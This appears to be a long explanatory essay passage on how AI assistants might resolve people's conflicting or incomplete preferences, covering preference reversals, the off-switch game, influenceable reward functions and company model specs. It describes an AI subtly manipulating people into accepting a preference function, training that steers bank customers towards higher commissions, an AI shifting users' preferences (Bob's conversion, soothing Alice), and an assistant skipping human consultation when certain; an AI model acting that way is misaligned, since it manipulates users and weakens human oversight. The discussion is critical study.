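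The person may also reject the resulting function. Armstrong expects that if an AI tells people what they really prefer, many will reject the answer simply because it came from a machine. He suggests involving them in building the function, and that if the designers were confident the function was safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less. The manipulation would also make their agreement worthless as evidence that the AI had got their preferences right.

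## Acting only on the comparisons that agree

An AI can also leave a conflict between a person's answers unresolved. It keeps every utility function that might reasonably describe what the person wants, such as the one that fits their choices and the one that fits their prices, and acts only on comparisons where all of these functions agree. It therefore discards an option only if another available option is better according to every function.

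### How the rule works

In this example, the contingent weighting model's two functions have exponents of 0.7 for choices and 0.95 for prices. The table adds a third bet and shows the sure sum equal in value to each bet under each function.

| | Worth on the choice reading | Worth on the pricing reading |
|---|---|---|
| 97% chance of $4 | $3.83 | $3.87 |
| 31% chance of $16 | $3.00 | $4.66 |
| 40% chance of $16 | $4.32 | $6.10 |

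If only the first two bets are available, the two readings rank them differently, so the assistant discards neither. If the third is also available, the assistant discards the first two, because the third is worth more than either of them on both readings. It can do this without knowing whether the person's choices or prices are the better guide.

A bet on $16 is better than the 97% chance of $4 on both readings if its chance of winning is above about 37%, and worse on both if the chance is below about 26%. In between, the readings disagree, so the assistant can't rank the two bets.

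A stricter rule, like Levi's, keeps only the options that are best on at least one reading. The two rules differ when one option is a compromise. In the lunch example, neither the healthy salad nor the enjoyable burger beats the sandwich on both counts, so the first rule keeps the sandwich. The stricter rule discards it because it is best on neither, even though someone torn between health and pleasure might well want it.

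The assistant also has to apply the rule to whole gambles instead of checking each outcome separately. Suppose someone can't rank an opera ticket against a football ticket, and adding a dollar to either one doesn't change that. One offer gives them the opera ticket if a coin lands heads and the football ticket if it lands tails. A second offer swaps the tickets and adds a dollar. However the coin lands, the person can't rank the two offers' results. But the second offer gives the same chance of each ticket, plus a dollar, so it is better on every reading. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine the conflict between a principle that requires people to prefer the second offer and one that permits them not to.

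### What forced choices hide

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, make a formal case for AI systems that allow for incomplete preferences. They extend an earlier model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which a person and an AI assistant play a game:

1. The person sends the assistant a record of her choices between possible actions.
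2. The assistant estimates her utility function from the record, and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. The assistant finds a new action that might improve on the status quo. It can carry out the action, drop it, or put it to her.
4. If the assistant puts the action to her, she either accepts it or switches the assistant off and keeps the status quo.

The assistant's only goal is to maximise her utility. If she never makes mistakes, consulting her can't lower her expected utility. If she sometimes does, whether consulting her is worthwhile depends on how certain the assistant is about what she prefers. Suppose it is sure that the new action is worth 10 to her and the status quo 6, and that she picks the better option 90% of the time. Acting alone gives 10, while consulting her gives 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 on average, so the assistant won't consult her. Now suppose it thinks the new action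 is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2. Acting alone gives 6 on average, but consulting her gives 9.6 in the first case and 5.6 in the second, an average of 7.6, so the assistant will consult her.

Benavoli and colleagues then consider someone who makes no mistakes but has two utility functions. If a questionnaire forces her to choose between options that the functions rank differently, she takes a weighted average of the two. The weights vary slightly from one occasion to the next. They prove that, to the assistant, she looks like a person with one utility function who makes random errors:

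P(she picks x over y) ≈ Φ([t × d₁ + (1 − t) × d₂] ÷ [τ × |d₁ − d₂|]).

Here d₁ and d₂ are x's score minus y's score on the first and second functions, t is the average weight on the first function, and τ is the standard deviation of that weight. Φ converts the result into a probability using the standard normal distribution.

For example, the 97% chance of $4 is 83 cents ahead of the 31% chance of $16 on the choice reading, and 79 cents behind on the pricing reading. If the weight she gives the choice reading varies from answer to answer, with an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she will pick the 97% bet about 73% of the time. If asked twice, she will contradict herself about 39% of the time. But she will almost always pick the 40% chance of $16 over either bet, because any mixture of the two readings favours it.

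An assistant that mistakes a person's wavering for error and is certain of her average utility function will never consult her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who compare AI responses for training should be able to say when they can't compare them. Their program recovered the shape of two utility functions from 100 simulated choices in which the person could select more than one option.

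Some evidence suggests that forced answers are least consistent where preferences are weak. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of AI responses twice, three days apart. They favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested the models only on strong ones. People could answer "about the same" but not "I can't compare these", so the results don't show whether they were nearly indifferent or had no ranking.

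The theoretical result also has limited relevance to preference reversals. Weights that vary at random make a person's answers vary when she is asked the same question repeatedly, but reversals that mostly go one way require the average weight to change between choosing and pricing. The assistant refuses to consult her only because it is certain of her utility function. An assistant that allowed for uncertainty about that function might consult her even if every answer had been forced.

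The guarantee is also weaker once people can leave options unranked. If a person makes no mistakes, consulting her is at least as good as acting alone on some reading of her preferences, but acting alone may also be at least as good as consulting her on some reading. If she owns the 97% bet and the assistant could swap it for the 31% bet, the agreement rule permits the assistant either to make the swap or to let her keep the bet she has. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant remains undecided in such cases and takes no action, but taking no action is one of the options it is undecided between.

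Their model also assumes that the person and the assistant agree about the facts. They acknowledge an objection by Garber and colleagues that the guarantees fail if the two have different beliefs. They prove that the person has no reason to lie, but only because the assistant has no goals besides hers, which a shop's assistant might. (The "non-Archimedean utilities" in the title concern a separate proposal, that a command to shut down should outrank any amount of success at other tasks.)

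### Choosing among the options that survive

When the rule leaves several options, the assistant still has to choose one. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) cites the economist Amartya Sen's view that maximising requires only choosing an option that isn't known to be worse than another. On this view, any of the remaining options is acceptable, which helps when a decision can't wait.

The most cautious approach is to keep the status quo. This avoids pointless swaps, but the result depends on where the person started. Two people with identical preferences will keep different bets if they were given different ones. Some decisions also have no status quo, such as when a traveller's flight has been cancelled and the assistant needs to book one of the alternatives.

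Picking at random is quick, but it treats options the person can't compare as if they were equally good. Bonatti, Faella and Sauro (2014) object in *Partial Preferences for Mediated Bargaining* that someone who finds two options equally good won't mind a coin toss, but someone who lacks the information to compare them may want to keep both open. If two hotels offer free cancellation, for example, an assistant could reserve a room at each until the traveller knows where her meetings will be.

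Sometimes the purpose of a decision can settle a choice that the comparisons leave open. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that people compare everyday options by values specific to the context, with no common scale behind them. In their example, a university must choose between a candidate with a stronger research record and one with better teaching scores. There may be no general answer to which candidate is better, but if the department mainly needs a teacher, an assistant could reasonably recommend the second. Walasek and Brown exclude gambles from their argument, and it is harder to see what purpose would settle the choice between the two bets.

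The assistant can also let the person decide. This makes most sense when the stakes are high, since she may know things about her situation that the assistant doesn't. But consulting her takes up her time, and Benavoli and colleagues show that if consulting has any drawback, an assistant that is certain of her utility function won't consult her, even if she never makes mistakes. If she has no ranking, she will also have to construct one, and how the assistant presents the options may influence it.

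### Permitted swaps that add up to a loss

An assistant that follows the rule one step at a time can leave the person much worse off. Suppose she starts with a 97% chance of $4, and a trader offers the assistant these swaps in order:

| Bet after each swap | Worth on the choice reading | Worth on the pricing reading |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 97% chance of $4 | $3.83 | $3.87 |
| 31% chance of $16 | $3.00 | $4.66 |
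| 97% chance of $3.20 | $3.06 | $3.10 |
| 31% chance of $11 | $2.06 | $3.21 |
| 97% chance of $2.20 | $2.11 | $2.13 |

Each swap improves her bet on one reading, so the rule permits it. After four swaps, though, she has a bet worth little more than half the original on both readings. The trader could continue this way until the bets were almost worthless.

An assistant that always kept the status quo would refuse the first swap. A less restrictive rule forbids taking anything worse than an option already given up, which would stop the trader at the second swap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit this rule to the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that money-pump arguments rest on a substantive assumption that is probably false.

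Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea into a more general rule. The assistant looks ahead at the plans still open to it and picks any acceptable plan that none of the other acceptable ones has previously beaten. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when the consequences of their choices are uncertain. This answers *Why Not Subagents?*, an earlier post arguing that incomplete preferences lead to such losses.

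Remembering past options makes the assistant behave as if the person had preferences she doesn't have. She has no ranking of the 31% chance of $16 and the 97% chance of $3.20, but an assistant that has given up the original bet will always keep the 31% chance. After enough decisions, it might act as if it had a complete ranking that depended on its early, arbitrary choices. Petersen proves that this can't happen if no new options appear, and that it is permanently limited if new options do appear. A commenter on the post objects that the rule just moves the problem to the start, when the assistant picks its plan.

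For an assistant serving one person, this seems a small sacrifice to avoid losses. But the assistant shouldn't store the refused swap as evidence that she prefers the $16 bet, since another assistant might later rely on that record when she has no earlier bet to protect.

### How often the readings disagree

The rule would be of little use if it rarely ruled anything out. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, tested this with Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which ranks only the pairs on which a person's choices never conflict. They used an experiment in which students chose between payment plans, and ten years of grocery purchases by people living alone. These are the results for the people whose choices were inconsistent:

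| | Payment plans | Groceries |
|---|---|---|
| People with inconsistent choices | 54 of 102 | All 1,193 |
| Pairs the criterion could still rank | 80% | 99.2% |
| Average number of options left on a menu | 1.32 | 1.31 |

So even when people contradict themselves, the comparisons that agree usually narrow a menu to one or two options. But the grocery figure probably makes the rule look more useful than it is. Someone who spends $300 one month could have afforded most of the baskets she buys in $200 months, so many of the ranked pairs just show that she prefers more groceries to fewer. The criterion also produced cycles for 19% of the shoppers, because the purchases didn't cover every possible menu.

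These data also contain only choices. Adding stated prices would remove some rankings, and for bets with big prizes it can leave a wide range of offers unranked. For someone with the average values from Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, the rule does not rank the $ bet against any offer between £6.55, the value her choices imply, and £18.32, the value she states.

A language model may also pick an option when the known preferences don't determine which is better. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models rankings and asked questions that the rankings sometimes didn't settle. For example, a person's ranking of single items often doesn't determine which of two bundles they would prefer. All four models almost always picked the bundle with the best single item, even over a bundle of 20 other items.

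Hosseini and colleagues also tried offering "not enough information" as an answer. On one type of question, this helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise when there was no answer, but led Claude 4.5 Sonnet to choose "not enough information" even when there was an answer. Newer models may do better. A designer could avoid the problem by using ordinary software to apply the rule, since checking whether one option beats another on every reading is simple arithmetic.

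### Who decides which readings count

Adding a reading can only remove verdicts, so the designer's choice of readings determines how much the assistant can do. If the designer included every reading that fits the person's behaviour, the assistant could never discard anything. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that one of those readings is the exact opposite of what the person wants, and on that reading even a free dollar might be bad for her.

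*Graph Aggregation* (2016) proves that there are limited ways to avoid this by combining the readings differently. Suppose a method may leave some pairs unranked, but must respect unanimous agreement and rank each pair using only how the readings rank that pair. With three or more options, the combined ranking then depends only on some group of readings, and it puts one option above another only when the whole group agrees. The designer would still have to decide which readings belong to the group. Methods that add up scores escape this result because they use the strength of preferences, but they need a common scale.

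Defenders of the agreement rule can reply that choosing a set of readings is easier than choosing one. Designers who disagree about whether to trust choices or prices can include both, and nearly everyone would exclude a reading in which the person prefers less money to more. The person can also help decide which readings describe her.

But including a doubtful reading can make an assistant refuse a good trade. Suppose someone owns the $ bet from Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, and a buyer offers £12 for it. If the bet is worth £6.55 to her, as her choices imply, and her stated value of £18.32 is a mistake, she should sell. An assistant that counts both readings can't tell whether she should, and if it then keeps the status quo, she misses a gain of £5.45.

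## Asking the person, and how the question shapes the answer

If a person's answers conflict, an assistant can ask them what they want to do about it. Asking is usually the best way to find out what someone meant by an unclear request. It works less well for preference reversals, because the assistant has to choose how to ask, and people who reverse answer differently depending on how they are asked.

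In the experiment by Tversky and colleagues, 83% of people chose the P bet, but only 26% priced it higher than the other bet. Suppose a bank's assistant gives each customer one of the two bets, and the customers respond as those people did. If the assistant asks which bet they would rather have, 83 out of 100 will get the P bet. If it asks what each bet is worth to them and gives them the one they value more, only 26 will. The choice of question therefore determines what at least 57 out of 100 customers receive, even though the assistant never lies, hides a fact or refuses a request.

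If the $ bet earns a higher commission and the developers train the assistant to increase commissions, training will favour the pricing question because it brings in more money, even if nobody at the bank intends this.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) treats asking people about their preferences as an intervention in how those preferences form. Its model separates an AI's actions, such as recommending a product, from the interaction structure, which covers how the AI presents information, frames options and asks for input. The AI learns which actions to take, while designers and institutions set the structure. This distinction is useful for a website with a fixed form, but an assistant that writes its own questions also controls part of the structure. A regulator could require every bank to ask in the same way, which would stop a bank's assistant from picking the question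 that makes the bank money, but whoever wrote the rule would then be determining many customers' answers.

### Preferences that an AI can change

A question may change what the person wants afterwards, as well as bring out one of two existing answers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to go against either her earlier request or her present one.

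The problem gets worse if developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction. It may have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet and the assistant, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

To study such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend the usual mathematical model of an AI's decisions. At each step, the person is in a cognitive state, which includes everything that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change the person's state.

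In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but as a conspiracy theorist he would rate it at 100. Here is what happens if the AI shows them to him three times:

| Who evaluates each step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at that step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
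| Bob as he was originally | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

An AI that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. That seems clearly wrong, but the numbers don't show why. If the AI were giving piano lessons to a child who hated them at first and later loved them, the same table would describe good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not be enough to determine which evaluation should count.

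They compare eight goals that a designer might give the AI, and find a problem with each:

| What the AI aims for | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as judged at the end | Objections people had before the AI changed them don't count |
| Satisfaction as judged at the start | Early views can become locked in |
| Satisfaction as judged by the person they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them improve on that person |
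| Satisfaction at each moment, without affecting how preferences develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Quick influence, such as clickbait, still pays |
| Satisfaction as judged by one approved reward function | Someone has to pick the function |
| A result no worse than inaction under every reward function | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

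An AI that relies on a person's original preferences can end up changing them, even though this approach seems the safest way to prevent such changes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original preferences will encourage him to become a poet, which changes his preferences, and will then keep him at it even though he loses 10 points per step by his new standards.

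Carroll and colleagues propose the last goal in the table themselves. The AI may follow a plan only if the plan scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. Among the plans that pass, the AI picks one that no other plan beats under one reward function without scoring lower under another.

Suppose someone owns a 97% chance of $4, and their choices and prices imply different utility functions. Under this rule, the assistant may not swap the bet for a 31% chance of $16, which is worse under the function implied by their choices. It may swap the bet for a 40% chance of $16, which is better under both functions. Acting only on agreement is less strict and permits the first swap because it is better under one function. It also permits a series of swaps that leaves the person with a nearly worthless bet, which the stricter rule blocks.

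Kanwal and Tran object that this rule would often recommend inaction, because inaction always qualifies. That slightly overstates the problem, since inaction always passes the first test but fails the second whenever another plan is better under one reward function and no worse under the rest. For Bob, inaction is still the only plan left, and Carroll and colleagues accept that this could happen in many areas. They suggest that if an AI can't do anything unambiguously good in some setting, people should ask whether to build it at all.

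The rule also requires a clear definition of doing nothing. This is fairly easy to give for a system that can stop showing Bob videos, but harder for an assistant that has to ask a question, because there is no neutral wording to compare other wordings with, and staying silent also affects the person who wanted help.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI is given everyone's possible reward functions and how its actions change them. This is unrealistic, but it makes their negative result stronger, because even this information doesn't determine which reward function the AI should follow. More seriously, their model cannot directly represent what people think about being influenced. Two people might change in the same way, one after asking for a tutor and the other after falling for an advertisement, and we would probably judge them differently.

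### Conditions on how preferences may change

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that influence on preferences is unavoidable and sometimes good. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, but only in ways that meet conditions on how the person changes. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. They then propose five conditions:

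1. **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between a person's layers, added up over time, stays below a limit. Someone who works longer hours to support their family, for example, shouldn't end up with a job that keeps them from the family.
2. **Reflective endorsement:** when the person looks back at the end, their dissatisfaction with how things went stays below a limit.
3. **Bounded influence:** the person's preferences don't move too far, or too fast, from what they would have been under some comparison policy.
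4. **Epistemic integrity:** the AI isn't expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape the person's preferences.
5. **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

Some of these conditions make up for weaknesses in others. Reflective endorsement alone doesn't protect Bob the conspiracy theorist, because he would happily endorse his conversion in hindsight. Bounded influence protects him because his preferences have moved a long way, and epistemic integrity also protects him if the theories are false.

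However, the formula for bounded influence can miss large changes in preferences, because it compares a person's average preferences under the AI's policy with their average preferences under the comparison policy. Suppose an assistant makes people either much keener on risk or much more cautious, with equal chances. If we measure attitudes to risk on a single scale, the two effects cancel out and the assistant appears to have no influence. Designers could fix this by measuring the distance between preferences for each possible outcome before averaging.

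Inner coherence has a similar problem. The person whose job keeps them from their family could resolve the conflict by caring less about the family. Kanwal and Tran would prefer that the person change the practical goal, but their formula measures only how much the layers disagree, so either change lowers the score.

Kanwal and Tran criticise an earlier proposal, full-stack alignment, for describing what coherent values should look like without giving a mechanism to produce them. Their proposal is more precise, but designers would still have to define the layers, choose a measure of distance, set the limits and pick the comparison policy. For an educational AI, they suggest a human tutor as the comparison. They concede that no intervention is an unsuitable comparison when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination.

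These conditions are easier to apply to a steady drift in someone's tastes than to a preference reversal. If a person had no ranking of two bets before the assistant asked, there is no earlier ranking to measure the influence against. The fifth condition is more helpful, because following it means keeping both bets available while the person thinks.

### Standards that come from the assistant's role

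Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat preferences as evidence about what people value, and argue that developers should align an AI system with norms suited to its role rather than with preferences. Similarly, we judge referees by the standards of refereeing, not by whether the players like the result.

When developers train language models on human judgements, annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than whether they would personally want it. For example, someone who dislikes poetry can still tell whether a response is a good sonnet.

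Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, or that a preference from one context applies in another. It accepts that some options may be incomparable, and helps the person make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It puts the person's values ahead of an immediate request, allows those values to develop, and respects other people's interests.

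This approach has a clear advantage for the bank's assistant. Under a norm against steering customers towards a higher commission, it must not pick the pricing question for profit, whatever the customers prefer. But if the assistant has no commission to gain, the norm doesn't determine whether it should ask for a choice or a price. Aiming to help someone make an informed choice doesn't settle this either, since the assistant still has to decide what to show first and what to compare it with.

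Giving values priority over immediate requests is also hard when the conflicting instructions both express values. Alice's first instruction expresses her concern for her health, but her later one may express a considered wish to stop worrying about food. The assistant can't tell which matters more to her by calling one a value and the other a request.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that they can't give a definitive list of norms, and say the people affected should negotiate and agree on them. Norms chosen this way would be more legitimate than norms a company chose privately. Wording would still affect the result, though, because people's views about what an assistant should do can depend on how the question is worded as much as their views about bets can.

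They also think that a single numerical scale can be good enough for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, because people are usually willing to trade one consideration against another. Preference reversals are a reason for caution even here. Choosing between two bets is about as narrow as a task can be, yet people weigh the chance of winning against the size of the prize differently when they choose between bets than when they put a price on each one.

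### Whether asking again gives stable answers

The obvious way to settle a reversal is to show the person both answers and ask which one they would keep. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews and in Kahneman's informal questions, some people settled on one answer and others didn't. Lichtenstein and Slovic pressed people to be consistent, and a different interviewer might have pushed them towards a different answer.

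Even if someone settles on an answer, asking may have created the preference. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people who chose between options came to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. Later studies found that this happens most often when the initial preference is weak or uncertain, as it often is when an assistant would need to ask. If the assistant asks someone to choose and gets the same answer a week later, that might show only that the first question had a lasting effect.

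Some of this effect may be an illusion, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose someone rates holidays in Lisbon and another city at 7 out of 10, but slightly prefers Lisbon. They choose Lisbon, and later rate it 8 and the other city 7. The choice may have changed their mind, or the first ratings may have been too coarse to show a preference they already had. To tell which, an experimenter could have some people rate the holidays twice before choosing. The choice can't have caused any change between those two sets of ratings.

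Asking again works better when the person has a fact wrong. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that students' preferences about education partly reflected mistaken theories, and that correcting those theories changed their preferences. An assistant should therefore check for misunderstandings before it treats a conflict as a hard choice. Checking will resolve fewer reversals over bets, since people reverse their preferences even when they know the exact chances and prizes.

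Asking the same question in several ways can at least show an assistant how much to rely on an answer. If a customer's answers vary, the assistant shouldn't treat any one of them as an instruction. But the extra questions take time, and most people won't want to answer six of them about a $4 bet.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want their models to do

Companies that build assistants have to give them some guidance on conflicting wishes. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Anthropic published it in January 2026 and uses it in training, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

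Under its constitution, Claude should consider what the person it is helping wants from the conversation, their deeper goals, standards they haven't mentioned, their right to make decisions about their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. It should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the person "really" wants. It should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but not ask more than it needs to during simple tasks.

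Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about people's long-term interests without being paternalistic. If someone decides on a risky personal venture, Claude can express concern but should respect the decision. Relying on Claude is fine if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills might.

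Claude must also avoid manipulation, which includes exploiting people's psychological biases, and must not create false impressions through misleading framing or selective emphasis. These rules would forbid it to use the pricing question as a trick to sell the $ bet. But "Which would you rather have?" and "What is each worth to you?" are both honest questions, and the rules don't determine which one Claude should ask in good faith. The constitution generally relies on Claude's judgement to balance considerations like these, and two reasonable judgements could lead to different advice for the same person.

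OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) plays a similar role for the models behind ChatGPT. The October 2025 version aims to give users as much autonomy as is safe and feasible. It says the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. The *Model Spec* also says the assistant should take extra care with actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

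If two of a user's instructions conflict, the later one normally replaces the earlier one. This default is sensible because people often change their minds and don't want to argue with software about it. In Alice's case, it would favour the fast food. But her first instruction was specifically about her later requests, so applying the default would defeat that instruction's purpose.

Always following the later message would be a poor way to resolve a preference reversal. Suppose someone tells the assistant to get them whichever bet they would choose, and then to get them whichever they would price higher. Under this rule, the order of the messages decides which bet they get. And if the person only chooses one bet and then states a higher value for the other, they haven't given a second instruction, so the assistant still has to work out what the stated value is evidence of.

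OpenAI has since revised the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update covering relationships between teenagers and assistants, requests based on false premises, and clearer statements about what an assistant can and can't do, along with other small changes.

### A savings decision

Suppose a user has £1,000 to save for a year and is choosing between a steady account and a long-shot product that offers a chance at a prize. Both guarantee the return of her deposit. She picks the steady account, but says that a year's chance at the prize is worth £90 to her. Then she asks the assistant to decide. From her answers to similar questions, the assistant estimates that she would take any certain payment above £30 instead of that chance.

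| | Steady account | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after a year | £40 for certain | 1% chance of £5,000, otherwise nothing |
| Average payment | £40 | £50 |
| Worth to her, according to her choices | £40 | £30 |
| Worth to her, according to her stated values | £40 | £90 |

If the assistant trusts her choice, it opens the steady account. The experiments give it some reason to trust the choice, because people often put a higher price on a long shot than their other decisions support. She also turned down something she priced at £90 for a certain £40, so £90 can't be the least she would accept for it. But she may have played it safe when choosing, or she may enjoy spending the year hoping to win. That enjoyment would be a real benefit, and the assistant could ask her about it.

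If it relies on her valuation, it picks the long shot. She then has a 99% chance of receiving nothing this year, and about a 90% chance of receiving nothing over ten years if she keeps it. This could still be right for someone who wants a small chance of a life-changing sum, but £5,000 may not change her life.

The assistant could also combine the answers, as Armstrong's method does with conflicting preferences. With equal weights, the long shot is worth (£30 + £90) ÷ 2 = £60, so it beats the steady account, which wins only if her choices get more than five sixths of the weight. Averaging also gives extreme answers more influence. If she had valued the long shot at £190, her choices would need almost 94% of the weight for the steady account to win, even though such a high valuation is probably less reliable.

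She has asked for a decision, but a rule of acting only where both readings agree can't choose between the two products, because each is better on one reading. The rule does exclude leaving the money in a current account that pays no interest, which is worse than either product on both readings. It would also replace the steady account with one that pays £45 on the same terms.

The assistant could therefore ask again more evenly. It would tell her that she chose one product but put a higher value on the other, without suggesting that either answer was the mistake. It would describe both products in the same terms and over the same period, perhaps as £400 for certain over ten years against a one-in-ten chance of winning at least once. Then it would ask which answer she wants to keep, and later repeat the question with the products in the opposite order.

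If she gives the same answer both times, the assistant has a reasonable basis for acting on it, though not a strong one, because someone answering at random would also give the same answer twice half the time. If her answer changes with the order, she probably has no settled preference, and more questions may just create one. The assistant should then say so and either recommend a product and explain why or suggest splitting the money between the two.

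How far the assistant should go depends on what a mistake would cost. The table shows the loss on each reading, assuming that her values grow in proportion to the sum and the time:

| | Gets the long shot, but her choices were right | Gets the steady account, but her stated value was right |
|---|---|---|
| £1,000, free to switch after a month | 83p | £4.17 |
| £1,000, fixed for a year | £10 | £50 |
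| £100,000, fixed for 20 years | £20,000 | £100,000 |

If she can switch after a month, answering a long series of questions would probably take more of her time than avoiding a mistake is worth. The assistant can open the steady account, explain that it followed her choice, and remind her about the long shot when she can switch. The reminder should describe both products again, because she may have come to prefer the steady account simply because she has it.

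The assistant shouldn't make the 20-year decision based on two conflicting answers, even though she asked it to decide. The assumption behind the last row is also doubtful, since people may be much more cautious with £100,000 than with £1,000. It would be better to ask her about the actual sum, keep the money somewhere accessible in the meantime, and suggest that she talk to an independent adviser.

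If the long-shot product puts her deposit at risk, the assistant should start with the steady account unless she clearly and repeatedly asks for the risk after seeing what she could lose. She can switch from the steady account later and will only have missed some prize draws, but if she starts with the long shot and loses money she needed for her retirement, changing her mind won't bring it back.
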